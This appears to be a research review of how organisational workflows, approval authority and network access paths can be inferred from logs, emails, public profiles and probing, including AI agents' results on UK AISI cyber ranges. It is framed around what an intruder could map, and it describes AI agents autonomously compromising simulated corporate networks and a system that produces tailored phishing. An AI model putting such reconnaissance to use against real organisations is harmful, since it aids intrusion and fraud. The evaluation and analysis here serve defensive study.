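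The study's scores measure how well 17 language models carry out the finished workflows with simulated customers and tools, not how accurately those workflows were extracted. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 45.0% of the tests on average across five automated judges, whose individual figures ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. Laskar and colleagues didn't score the extracted workflows against the companies' own procedures, so the study shows that extraction is possible at this scale but not how often it is right.

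Its quality control would also hide some of what an attacker might look for. The automated judge repaired workflows that lacked steps or left out identity verification, which is sensible for a company that wants to deploy them. But if staff at one company often forgot to verify callers, the repair would add the missing check and the finished workflow wouldn't show the lapse. *SiriusHelper* (2026), which extracts troubleshooting procedures from old support tickets on big-data platforms, similarly removes redundant branches and keeps only the best-supported cause of each problem. Like many of the older discovery programs, these systems are designed to produce a clean procedure for the usual case.

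### Written procedures

A policy document gives the exact wording of a rule, but that wording can be ambiguous. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) uses the phrase "patients with diabetes and impaired renal function or proteinuria". This could mean diabetic patients who have either of the other two conditions, or it could mean patients with both diabetes and impaired kidneys, plus anyone with proteinuria (protein in the urine). A purchasing policy that requires a second signature for "new suppliers and large orders or foreign payments" is ambiguous in the same way, and an outsider can't ask the author which reading is meant.

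Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, find that language models often draw ill-formed diagrams from written procedures or misread the procedures' conditional logic. Their system, text2flow, checks for each fault separately. A language model drafts a diagram, and a simulator follows its paths from start to end and reports dead ends and unreachable steps. Another check has a language model describe each branching point in words and compares the description with the original passage. The system then revises the diagram and repeats the process. Ying and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods on PAGED, a collection of 3,394 documents paired with diagrams.

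The simulator can't catch every fault that matters. If a policy requires approval from both the manager and finance, a diagram that accepts either one will still run from start to end. Only a comparison with the text would expose the mistake, and a language model makes that comparison too. In the medical example, a process that uses the wrong database column also runs normally but makes wrong decisions. Errors in the rules are again the hardest to notice, because a broken sequence stops the process.

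Some organisations write their workflows as software. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 publicly shared templates for n8n, a platform that connects applications into automated workflows. Each template records the steps, the connections between them and settings such as how often to check an inbox. An intruder who found a company's own workflow file could read its exact conditions instead of inferring them.

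The file describes a workflow's design, and Tang and colleagues caution that it doesn't fully reveal what happens at run time, such as whether a backup branch is ever used. They also found that steps requiring a person's approval were relatively uncommon. That doesn't show that companies automate without approval, since the templates are public examples and a manager may well give consent by email before the automation starts.

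### Recordings of screen work

A screen recording shows what somebody did, even if the manual requires something else. *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) is an early large test of whether models can turn such recordings into written procedures. It contains 2,928 recordings of people completing 598 tasks on copies of four kinds of website. The researchers gave GPT-4 different amounts of evidence and compared its instructions with those written by the people who had done the tasks.

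With only a one-line description of the task, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.49. Adding screenshots raised this to 0.71, and adding a log of clicks and keystrokes raised it to 0.82, when the output included 88% of the reference steps. So a model could get more than half of the final score by knowing how websites usually work. GPT-4 also added plausible steps that nobody had taken, such as opening a page that was already on the screen.

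GPT-4 was much better at judging whether the person in a recording had achieved the goal (F1 of 0.90) than whether they had followed a given procedure exactly (0.27). The difference matters when trying to find out whether staff skip a required step. These scores are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and the tasks were short, averaging 37 seconds. None of the recordings came from real companies.

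Later work mostly tries to teach an AI agent a task from one demonstration. *UI-Mate* (2026) turns the demonstration into a saved workflow, because models lack information about a company's internal tools or an individual's habits. *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) converts raw clicks into descriptions of the buttons clicked, so an agent can find the same buttons on a different screen. *GUITrans2Act* (2026) does something similar for Android phones and reduces invented actions, though long loading animations and subtle changes on the screen can still cause errors.

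These systems need a usable sequence of actions, which isn't the same as a rule. A recording may show a clerk sending an invoice to finance without showing why. It also usually covers only one person's work, so the next approver's actions would be on another recording. To infer the rule, an observer would have to compare several cases with different outcomes, as with a log.

### Watching and asking

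An observer with a transcript or a recording sees only the cases that happened to occur. A customer or a user of a public service can also choose a question and see how the system responds. One well-chosen question may show which of two possible rules applies, while many ordinary cases may never include one that distinguishes them.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared observing a system with querying it. The systems were small programs, artificial languages and an economic equation, presented as black boxes with visible inputs and outputs but hidden workings. When GPT-4o only received random examples, its performance stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method designed for the same problems kept improving up to a hundred. GPT-4o also kept improving when it could choose further inputs.

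A fresh run of GPT-4o that received the chosen examples as a finished list did worse than the run that had chosen them. Geng and colleagues conclude that part of the gain comes from the model testing its own hypotheses. They also examined 20 failures for each kind of black box. GPT-4o had read too much into the examples in 17 of the 20 program failures, and had overlooked what they showed in 16 of the 20 equation failures.

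Choosing good questions is a skill in itself. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, gave 19 models 10 or 20 turns to work out each of 96 hidden systems, including circuits, ciphers and opponents in games. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered over 70% of the test questions correctly for most of the easy systems and about 40% for most of the hard ones. The models were commonly weak at planning and didn't adapt their questions efficiently to what they had already learned. The study tested 2025 models on systems that always followed their rules, but a real refund department may apply its rules inconsistently.

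### What automata learning proves

Computer scientists have studied for decades how many questions it takes to reconstruct a hidden system. In *automata learning*, the system is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states. Each input moves the machine to a state that depends only on its current state and the input. In the simplest version, the machine accepts or rejects a whole sequence of inputs.

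The learner can't see the states but can define them by behaviour. Let *L* be the set of sequences that the machine accepts. Two histories *u* and *v* lead to equivalent states if no continuation *w* ever separates them:

$$u \sim v \quad \text{if, for every } w, \quad uw \in L \Leftrightarrow vw \in L$$

If a help desk treats customers the same way from then on whether they first gave a name or an account ID, those two histories belong to the same group and lead to the same state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates, a finite-state machine has finitely many such groups, and the smallest machine with the same behaviour has one state for each. A learner who finds all the groups and the moves between them therefore knows the system's complete behaviour.

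In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that does this with two types of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete model and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence that only one of the two accepts. L* uses membership queries to sort histories into groups, builds a model from those groups and submits it in an equivalence query. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so the process must end.

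For a machine with *n* states and *k* possible inputs, L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives the number of membership queries as

$$O(kn^2m)$$

where *m* is the length of the longest counterexample. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) introduced an algorithm called L# that lowers this to

$$O(kn^2 + n\log m)$$

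For a machine with ten states and five inputs, and counterexamples of up to 20 steps, the first formula gives 10,000 queries and the second about 540, leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples both. That growth is manageable for software under test, but the benchmarks for language models allow far fewer questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) has models obtain missing facts from a simulated operator and stops them after 15 messages.

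The guarantee depends on the equivalence query. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts an earlier result by Edward Moore that membership queries alone can't identify a machine in finite time. However many sequences the learner has tried, a larger machine might match all the results so far and differ on the next. A learner that knows the number of states can identify the machine, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many queries. For example, a combination lock with ten states and five inputs might open on only one of almost two million possible sequences of nine inputs.

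Companies don't answer equivalence queries from strangers. In practice, learners approximate these queries by testing the model on more sequences, which can reveal a mistake but can't rule one out. A little like the lock, an emergency route that opens only under an unusual combination of conditions can stay hidden from someone whose model predicts every ordinary response.

Observation alone gives even less assurance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) built compact state machines from records of AI agents at work that helped predict the agents' next steps and failures. The method uses only sequences that occurred, so, like an event log, it can't establish what a system forbids.

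### Why organisations don't fit the theory

The theory allows for hidden states as long as the learner's inputs control them. In an organisation, much of the state changes for other reasons, such as spending from the monthly budget, a fraud alert or another customer's order. The same request may then get a different answer at another time, and the learner can't tell which unseen change was responsible. A customer also can't reset the system before each question, as standard membership queries require, because the company keeps a record of earlier refunds.

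Hidden state is hard to infer even in a game. One task in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is to probe an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs, some of which depend on a shared hidden state. The best human player reached 70 points at one stage, against a reference score of 100, but averaged only 19.

People also use discretion. In the Salesforce study, more than a quarter of the human chats broke the official workflow at some point, though that includes slips as well as deliberate exceptions. Standard L* treats every answer as reliable, but even if staff followed the rule 99% of the time, independently in each case, the chance of getting 500 answers without an exception would be under 1%. Researchers have extended L*-like algorithms to some non-deterministic systems, but an observer would still need repeated answers to distinguish a rule from a favour, and repeated odd requests may lead staff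 to treat the observer differently.

Rate limits further reduce the number of questions the learner can ask, and the rules may change before it finishes. L# generally could not learn even the ten-state machine from a few dozen answers.

These obstacles apply to identifying a whole system. A single simple rule is much easier to learn, and a company may explain it to anyone who asks. Shops, for example, tell customers whether they can return something without a receipt.

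## Inferring roles and authority from communications

An observer who learns that purchases over 10,000 go to finance still doesn't know who in finance approves them, because rules mention departments and job titles rather than people. Messages may reveal the names, since colleagues who work together write to each other and managers tend to have different correspondence from their staff. Researchers have studied these patterns since the early 2000s, mostly using only the sender, recipient and date. Nearly all of their tests concern a person's rank in the organisation chart, but a senior person may not have the authority to approve a particular purchase.

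Most studies draw a network in which each person is a point and a line joins each pair of correspondents. *Degree centrality* is the share of other people with whom someone exchanges messages, so 60 occasional correspondents count for more than three constant ones. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often someone lies on the shortest route through the network between two other people. An assistant who is the only link between two departments can score highly with few correspondents. Some researchers also look at response patterns, such as who replies to whom.

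### Handovers in the ten purchases

An event log with names in it allows a more exact kind of network. One person hands over work to another when the first completes a step and the second performs the next step in the same case. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) treats the number of handovers between two people as a sign of how strong their working relationship is. In *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, van der Aalst, Reijers and Song divide that number by the total number of places in the log where a handover could have happened:

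$$W(i,j) = \frac{\text{handovers from } i \text{ to } j}{\sum_{c}(|c|-1)}$$

Here |*c*| is the number of steps in case *c*. Suppose that in the ten purchases described earlier, one clerk enters every request and places every order, a manager and a finance controller give the approvals, and a payments officer pays. Seven purchases have four steps and three have five, so there are 33 possible handovers.

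| From | To | Handovers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Manager | 10 | 0.30 |
| Manager | Clerk | 7 | 0.21 |
| Manager | Finance controller | 3 | 0.09 |
| Finance controller | Clerk | 3 | 0.09 |
| Clerk | Payments officer | 10 | 0.30 |

The clerk takes part in 30 of the 33 handovers, the manager in 20, the payments officer in 10 and the finance controller in six. The clerk is therefore at the centre of this network despite approving nothing, while the finance controller, who decides on the largest purchases, is at the edge. Van der Aalst and colleagues also count how often one person's step falls between two steps by somebody else, which may mean that the second person has subcontracted work to the first. In seven of the purchases, the manager's approval falls between the clerk's request and order, which could make it look as if the clerk had subcontracted the approval to the manager.

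Van der Aalst and colleagues tried their measures on 4,988 invoices handled by 43 employees at a provincial office of the Dutch public works department. The same two employees ranked in the top two on three of four centrality measures. They comment that the most central people normally have a powerful position, but high centrality would fit a busy clerk just as well. A better sign of hierarchy is one person frequently reassigning work to another and never the reverse. They also propose this measure, but couldn't try it because the Dutch log contained no reassignments.

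Email is harder to use this way because it lacks case numbers. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that it is difficult to separate messages that carry out a step, such as deciding on a loan, from those that arrange a meeting.

### Managers near the middle at HP Labs

Email shows some of an organisation's structure even without case numbers or content. In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman used 185,773 emails that 485 HP Labs employees sent each other between November 2002 and February 2003. They looked only at senders and recipients, and left out messages to more than ten people. They linked two employees if the pair had exchanged at least 30 emails and each had sent at least five of them.

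With no information about the organisation chart, a program then drew the network as if people repelled each other and the links were springs pulling them together. Afterwards the researchers measured each person's distance from the centre of the drawing, which they scaled to a height and width of 1, and looked up how many levels separated that person from the lab's director.

| Distance from centre | Average levels below director | People |
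|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 2.05 | 23 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3.43 | 71 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3.88 | 91 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.01 | 83 |
| Over 0.4 | 3.66 | 51 |

The innermost 23 people were clearly more senior on average. Outside that group, distance from the centre had little relation to rank, and people at the very edge were slightly more senior than those just inside it. These averages don't show how many of the 23 were managers.

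The same emails were better at revealing who worked together. Another program divided the staff into 66 groups, 49 of which lay entirely within one lab or unit. The researchers interviewed 16 people from seven groups, and all recognised their group as real, though six said one member didn't belong. Every group had a manager or coordinator, but the researchers had to learn who that was from the interviewees. One group brought together people from three labs to work on printer hardware under a technology transfer project manager. An outsider with only the organisation chart would probably have missed that arrangement.

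### Predicting rank at Enron and a Polish manufacturer

Much of the later work uses email from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The public collection contains the mailboxes of 158 employees, so it includes other people's messages only if they were exchanged with one of these employees. Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, searched the attachments for organisation charts and recorded the reporting lines of 1,518 people. This gave them 13,724 pairs in which one person ranked above the other, either directly or through other managers.

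Agarwal and colleagues then tested a simple rule that the person with more correspondents is the senior one. It was right for 83.9% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested it only on pairs in which one person was known to be above the other, so the test didn't measure whether the rule could identify who reported to whom. Only 2,155 of the pairs were a manager and a direct subordinate, and they didn't score those separately.

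The way investigators collected the mail also made the rule more accurate. The rule was right 93.8% of the time when the collection included only one of the two people's mailboxes, 79.3% when it included both, and 74.6% when it included neither. Investigators had chosen people likely to matter to the case, who tended to be senior, and a complete mailbox shows more of a person's correspondents than the scattered messages found in other people's mailboxes.

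The rule can do well on pairs and still fail to pick out the people in charge. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked employees by several kinds of centrality and found only two of the main executives in the top tens. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, came fourth on betweenness, and the president, Greg Whalley, came eighth on another measure. The two results are compatible because the pair test compares managers only with people below them, while a ranking of the whole company also compares them with well-connected people elsewhere.

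Nurek and Michalski (2020), in *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, gave learning programs more information about each person. They used nine months of email from a Polish manufacturing company, with 20 managers and 134 other office staff, and the Enron email of 130 people. Their 16 features included several kinds of centrality, membership of tightly connected groups, how much a person's contacts changed from month to month, weekend work and, for the manufacturer only, overtime. The programs had to separate managers from everyone else or, in a harder version, also divide the managers into two levels. The scores are F1, averaged with equal weight for each level.

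| Company | Levels | Random labels | Best learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturer | 3 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Enron | 2 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Enron | 3 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

With so few managers, a program can score about 0.78 even if nearly half the people it identifies as managers are not. It would do so if it found 14 of the manufacturer's 20 managers and also flagged 11 ordinary employees. Telling the two levels of management apart was much harder, yet an observer would need to do so to know whose approval comes after whose.

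These figures also come from the best of many settings, and the programs were trained on employees of the same company whose levels were already known. An intruder with a staff directory could supply some of those levels, but an outsider might have none. Nurek and Michalski also tested a method that spreads known levels from people to their correspondents. At Enron it beat the other programs only when it was given more than 70% of the levels at the start.

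### A much larger company

Enron may be a poor guide to other companies. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, object that its mailboxes belonged mostly to upper management in a failing and unusually dysfunctional business. They studied Microsoft instead, using its official reporting lines and the number of emails between each pair of employees in May 2019. Their data covered 241,718 people, and they divided the company into 88 teams, each under someone two steps below the chief executive.

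Some of the patterns held. On average, people higher up had more correspondents and more mail, and pairs who were close in the hierarchy wrote to each other more. Senior people's emails were also reciprocated more often than they themselves reciprocated the emails they received. (Reciprocation here only means that both people wrote at some point in the month. The researchers had no individual messages, so they couldn't tell a reply from an unrelated email, or filter out mass mailings.)

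Rebuilding the hierarchy itself was less successful. Josephs and colleagues tested two published methods on the 72 teams with no more than 3,000 members. One method assumes that contact declines with distance in the hierarchy, and the other that senior people are reluctant to write to junior ones. Neither was consistently better than a baseline that connected everyone in the team through the pairs who wrote to each other least. The best results came from linking the pairs who exchanged the most mail first and continuing until everyone was connected, skipping any link that would close a loop.

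The researchers found more contact between senior and junior staff than the published theories predict, which probably explains some of the failure. Both the baseline and its opposite recovered the top of the hierarchy better than the lower levels. Most everyday approvals presumably happen at those lower levels, and the top is the part a company is most likely to publish on its website.

### Reading the messages as well as counting them

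Language models can use the content of messages, which all of these methods ignore. Earlier attempts to use the text of Enron's emails brought no advantage. Agarwal and colleagues tested a program that looked for phrases associated with rank in the emails between two people. It correctly identified the senior person in 82.4% of pairs, while counting each person's correspondents did so in 87.6% of the same pairs. The program also worked only for people who had written to each other, which was about a fifth of the 13,724 pairs.

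Some differences in wording are small but real clues to a person's authority. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) summarises experiments in which groups of two to four people worked on assigned tasks. The leaders said "we" more and "I" less than the others. Other research suggests that people with less power tend to adopt the style of the person they are talking to. These are differences between groups of people, so they would be weak evidence of one employee's authority when found in that person's emails.

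A language model can also use explicit statements in messages. If one colleague tells another that the contract is waiting for Maria's signature, the model can learn something about Maria's role even though she neither sent nor received the message. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a model that received each Enron employee's mail correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Message counts might have shown that the two wrote to each other a lot, but not why. This is a single striking case and doesn't show how often such inferences are right.

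Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, measured how accurately language models infer expertise, rather than roles or authority. Seven models read 27,188 Slack messages by 43 people and estimated how much each person knew about various subjects. The researchers compared these estimates with self-ratings from 27 of the people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average error of 21%. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would give an error of 25%, so this may be only a modest improvement on having no messages. Having more messages from a person made little difference. Self-ratings are also an uncertain standard, since people misjudge their own knowledge.

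*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) addresses approval more directly. It uses employees' emails to build profiles that note whether each person has decision-making power and whether they approve or deny requests. The profiles are for simulating an email network, and an entry can be wrong about the real employee but still make the simulated one behave plausibly.

The Enron emails are now an awkward test of whether a language model can infer roles from communications. They have been public for two decades, and newspapers and books have described the company's executives at length, so the model's training data may well include both the emails and the coverage. A model that identifies Kenneth Lay as the man in charge could be drawing on that data rather than inferring his role from the messages. A fair test would need private messages from an organisation that does not appear in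 the training data.

### Public profiles

Most outsiders cannot access an organisation's messages, but they can read what its employees publish about themselves. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, built a demonstration system that collects the public LinkedIn profiles and posts of a company's leaders. TrendAI claims in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* that the system can profile an entire leadership team and produce tailored phishing material in under half an hour. The system uses the leaders' job titles and roles to arrange them into what TrendAI calls a "perceived" hierarchy.

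The claim about speed comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and no independent test of it has been found. The article also doesn't report any check of the hierarchy against the real organisation chart, which would have been easy because Trend Micro itself was the example target.

Job titles are only a rough guide to rank. At Enron, 40 of the 130 people in Nurek and Michalski's data were vice presidents, presidents or chief executives, though the collection favoured senior staff. A title like "vice president, operations" may roughly indicate someone's rank and area of work to an outsider, but it is much less likely to reveal how much that person can spend without a second signature. An approximate hierarchy doesn't amount to an approval chain, though it may be enough for someone choosing whom to impersonate.

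### From rank to approval authority

An observer with an accurate organisation chart still wouldn't know who releases a payment, because senior people delegate much of this work. A director may let a deputy sign anything below a certain amount, or give approval in conversation and have an assistant enter it in the system. Everyone may also wait for a particular engineer's opinion before ordering equipment, although no rule requires it. The chart would lead the observer to someone too senior in the first two cases, and it may not include the engineer at all.

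Nurek and Michalski found that managers at the Polish company were not always central in the email network, and suggest that support staff writing on their behalf may be one reason. *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network* (Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz, 2014) maps email at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including two groups that did similar theoretical research. In the smaller group, the two people with the highest betweenness were managers and the third was on the technical support staff. In the larger one, administrative assistants, seminar organisers and project leaders scored about as highly as the managers.

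Whole departments can be central for the same reason. Sims and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 most central units at Los Alamos were in operations, which covers areas such as safety and buildings, probably because nearly everyone else uses their services. A purchasing office would very likely be central too, whether it decides on orders or only passes them on.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss authority that someone has. For their three-level version of Enron, Nurek and Michalski put in-house lawyers in the lowest level, with traders and other regular employees. That is reasonable for a study of management rank, but in many companies a contract can't go ahead until a lawyer has agreed to it. A model with a perfect score on this test would still classify that lawyer as having no authority over others.

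We found no study that infers who can approve something from messages or public profiles and then checks the answer against who really can. Existing tests compare their results with organisation charts, job levels, reporting lines or people's ratings of themselves. A test of approval authority would need the company's list of who may sign for what and a record of who did sign, since the two often differ.

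Scores for identifying rank can't replace that test. Suppose a method identified the right senior person 80% of the time, and those people released half of their cases themselves. It would name the person who released a given case only about 40% of the time, not counting cases where it picked the wrong senior person but happened to name the releaser. These figures are invented, but the share of cases that senior people release themselves could vary a great deal between offices, and nobody seems to have measured it.

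## Mapping access paths in capture-the-flag and cyber-range tests

Access paths are much easier to test than approval chains, which may depend on habit. Computer settings determine who can log in to a server, and an observer with some access can try a login and usually find out at once whether it works. Researchers have run many such tests on AI systems.

### Access paths as a graph

An access path runs through a graph whose points are accounts, machines, permissions and files. A connection from one point to another means that someone who controls the first can gain the second. Some connections require two things at once, such as a password and access to the right part of the network. In the small invented example that follows, an intruder starts with a purchasing clerk's account.

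| To gain | The intruder must already control |
|---|---|
| Office computer | Clerk's account |
| Purchasing folder | Clerk's account |
| Maintenance account | Office computer |
| Finance network | Office computer |
| Payment server | Maintenance account and finance network |

Let *H*ₜ be the set of things the intruder controls after *t* rounds. For each row *i*, let *R*ᵢ be what the row requires and *g*ᵢ what it gives. Then

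$$H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{\, g_i : R_i \subseteq H_t \,\}$$

The first round adds the office computer and the purchasing folder, the second adds the maintenance account and the finance network, and the third adds the payment server. Anyone with the full table can do this calculation, and a program can do it quickly even for a large company.

An intruder using the clerk's account may see only the top two rows of the table, and the others come into view as they gain control of more machines. Until then they have to guess. They may suspect that a maintenance account exists because most companies have one, look for it, find that this company does things differently and correct their map. Each correction may change where it makes sense to look next, so they can't complete the map before they start using it.

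*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as write. These agents work in a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and examining the result. Some also keep a record outside the model, such as a graph of the machines they have found. Without a good record, an agent may retry a password that has already failed, or treat an earlier guess as a fact and base the rest of its map on it.

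The purchasing folder, which explains who approves payments, is a dead end in the example because nothing else in the table requires it. The intruder can reach the payment server without opening it.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

Most early tests of AI hacking skill were capture-the-flag tests, self-contained exercises that the player solves by finding a hidden piece of text. The player knows that the system contains a weakness and doesn't have to decide which of many machines to examine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, started to build its own simulated networks, or cyber ranges. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem said it did so because the public exercises it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

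The best models can also now solve most of the puzzles in these tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in a suite of self-contained exercises on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of those tasks takes a human expert at least eight hours.

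Such a score shows that a model can recognise and exploit a weakness once it is looking in the right place. AISI notes that its own tasks likewise test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. In a range, the agent has to find out what is there, decide which discoveries are worth pursuing and use what it learned on one machine to get into the next.

### The 32-step range

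AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials.

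| Model | Reported | Full completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |

(The April figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the others from AISI.)

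Ten attempts are too few to rank the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also solved AISI's other range, a simulated industrial site called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the 32 steps.

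These results include some mapping, since a model can't get far in a network it knows nothing about, but they don't show how accurate its map was. The 32 steps combine finding things with breaking into them, and AISI's averages don't separate the two. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

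When a test is a chain of steps, failing one step also leaves the later ones untested. The April version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Similarly, if a model can't break into one machine, the test can't show whether it would have understood the network behind it.

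The range makes mapping easier than it would be in a real company in at least two ways. AISI's designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them into a chain, so a route always exists. Models also aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so a wrong guess wastes only time and computing. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders of a real network have a 5% chance of noticing each wrong guess. An intruder who needs 20 wrong guesses to complete the map would have about a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. An agent on the range could make 2,000 wrong guesses and still get full marks.

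### A range without a planted route

In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range, "Zero Energy", which removes the first of these advantages. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route through it. The agents received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

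GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost completed the 32-step range, failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly its fastest run.)

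The technical report describes behaviour that AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can build its own map from partial observations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models identified attack paths AISI had not intentionally placed.

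However, the models had less to discover than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over other machines. The network had automated protection but no security team to investigate alarms, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

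*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular from September, reports a more cautious result. The model solved all of Irregular's single-skill exercises in network attack, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different networks, so "hardened" may not mean the same thing in both evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol's results illustrate the gap between exercises and ranges, since it solved 94% of the exercises but made no progress on Zero Energy. But Zero Energy is harder in several ways, so the missing route may explain only part of the failure.

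### Agents with and without an expert's plan

If finding the route is a large part of the difficulty, an agent should do much better when given it. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated Windows network. The agents started with control of one machine and had to reach a protected file on another. The simpler scenario had nine tasks, while the harder one had ten and required more moves between machines.

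In one condition, the agent received an expert's plan that listed the tasks in order, with a way to check each. In another, it received some background facts, such as how the company names its machines, and had to make its own plan. The fully autonomous agent got only the goal and whatever it could see from its starting machine. It explored the network over several rounds and built a graph of machines, accounts, credentials and privileges, labelling every entry as observed or inferred. Software then merged the graphs from all the rounds and, where they overlapped, kept observed entries over inferred ones.

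| Model | Simpler: expert's plan | Simpler: own plan | Simpler: autonomous | Harder: expert's plan | Harder: own plan | Harder: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

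(Tasks completed in the best of several runs. A fifth model, DeepSeek V3.2, completed at most two tasks, partly because the service that hosted it returned errors.)

The fractions are hard to compare across columns because agents without the expert's plan wrote their own lists of tasks. Sonnet 4.5, working autonomously in the simpler scenario, completed 16 of its 20 tasks but did not gain access to the target. Opus 4.5, following its own plan, failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but found another way in and read the file. In both scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also completed more tasks in the autonomous condition than with its own plan, probably more because of variation between runs than because having less information helped.

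Time and computing are a better measure of how much the plan helped. With the plan, Sonnet 4.5 finished the simpler scenario in 17 minutes and used 129,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Working autonomously, it ran for 199 minutes and used 1.25 million tokens without reaching the file. Besides a map, the plan specified what to do at each stage and how to tell whether it had worked, so the map accounts for only part of this difference.

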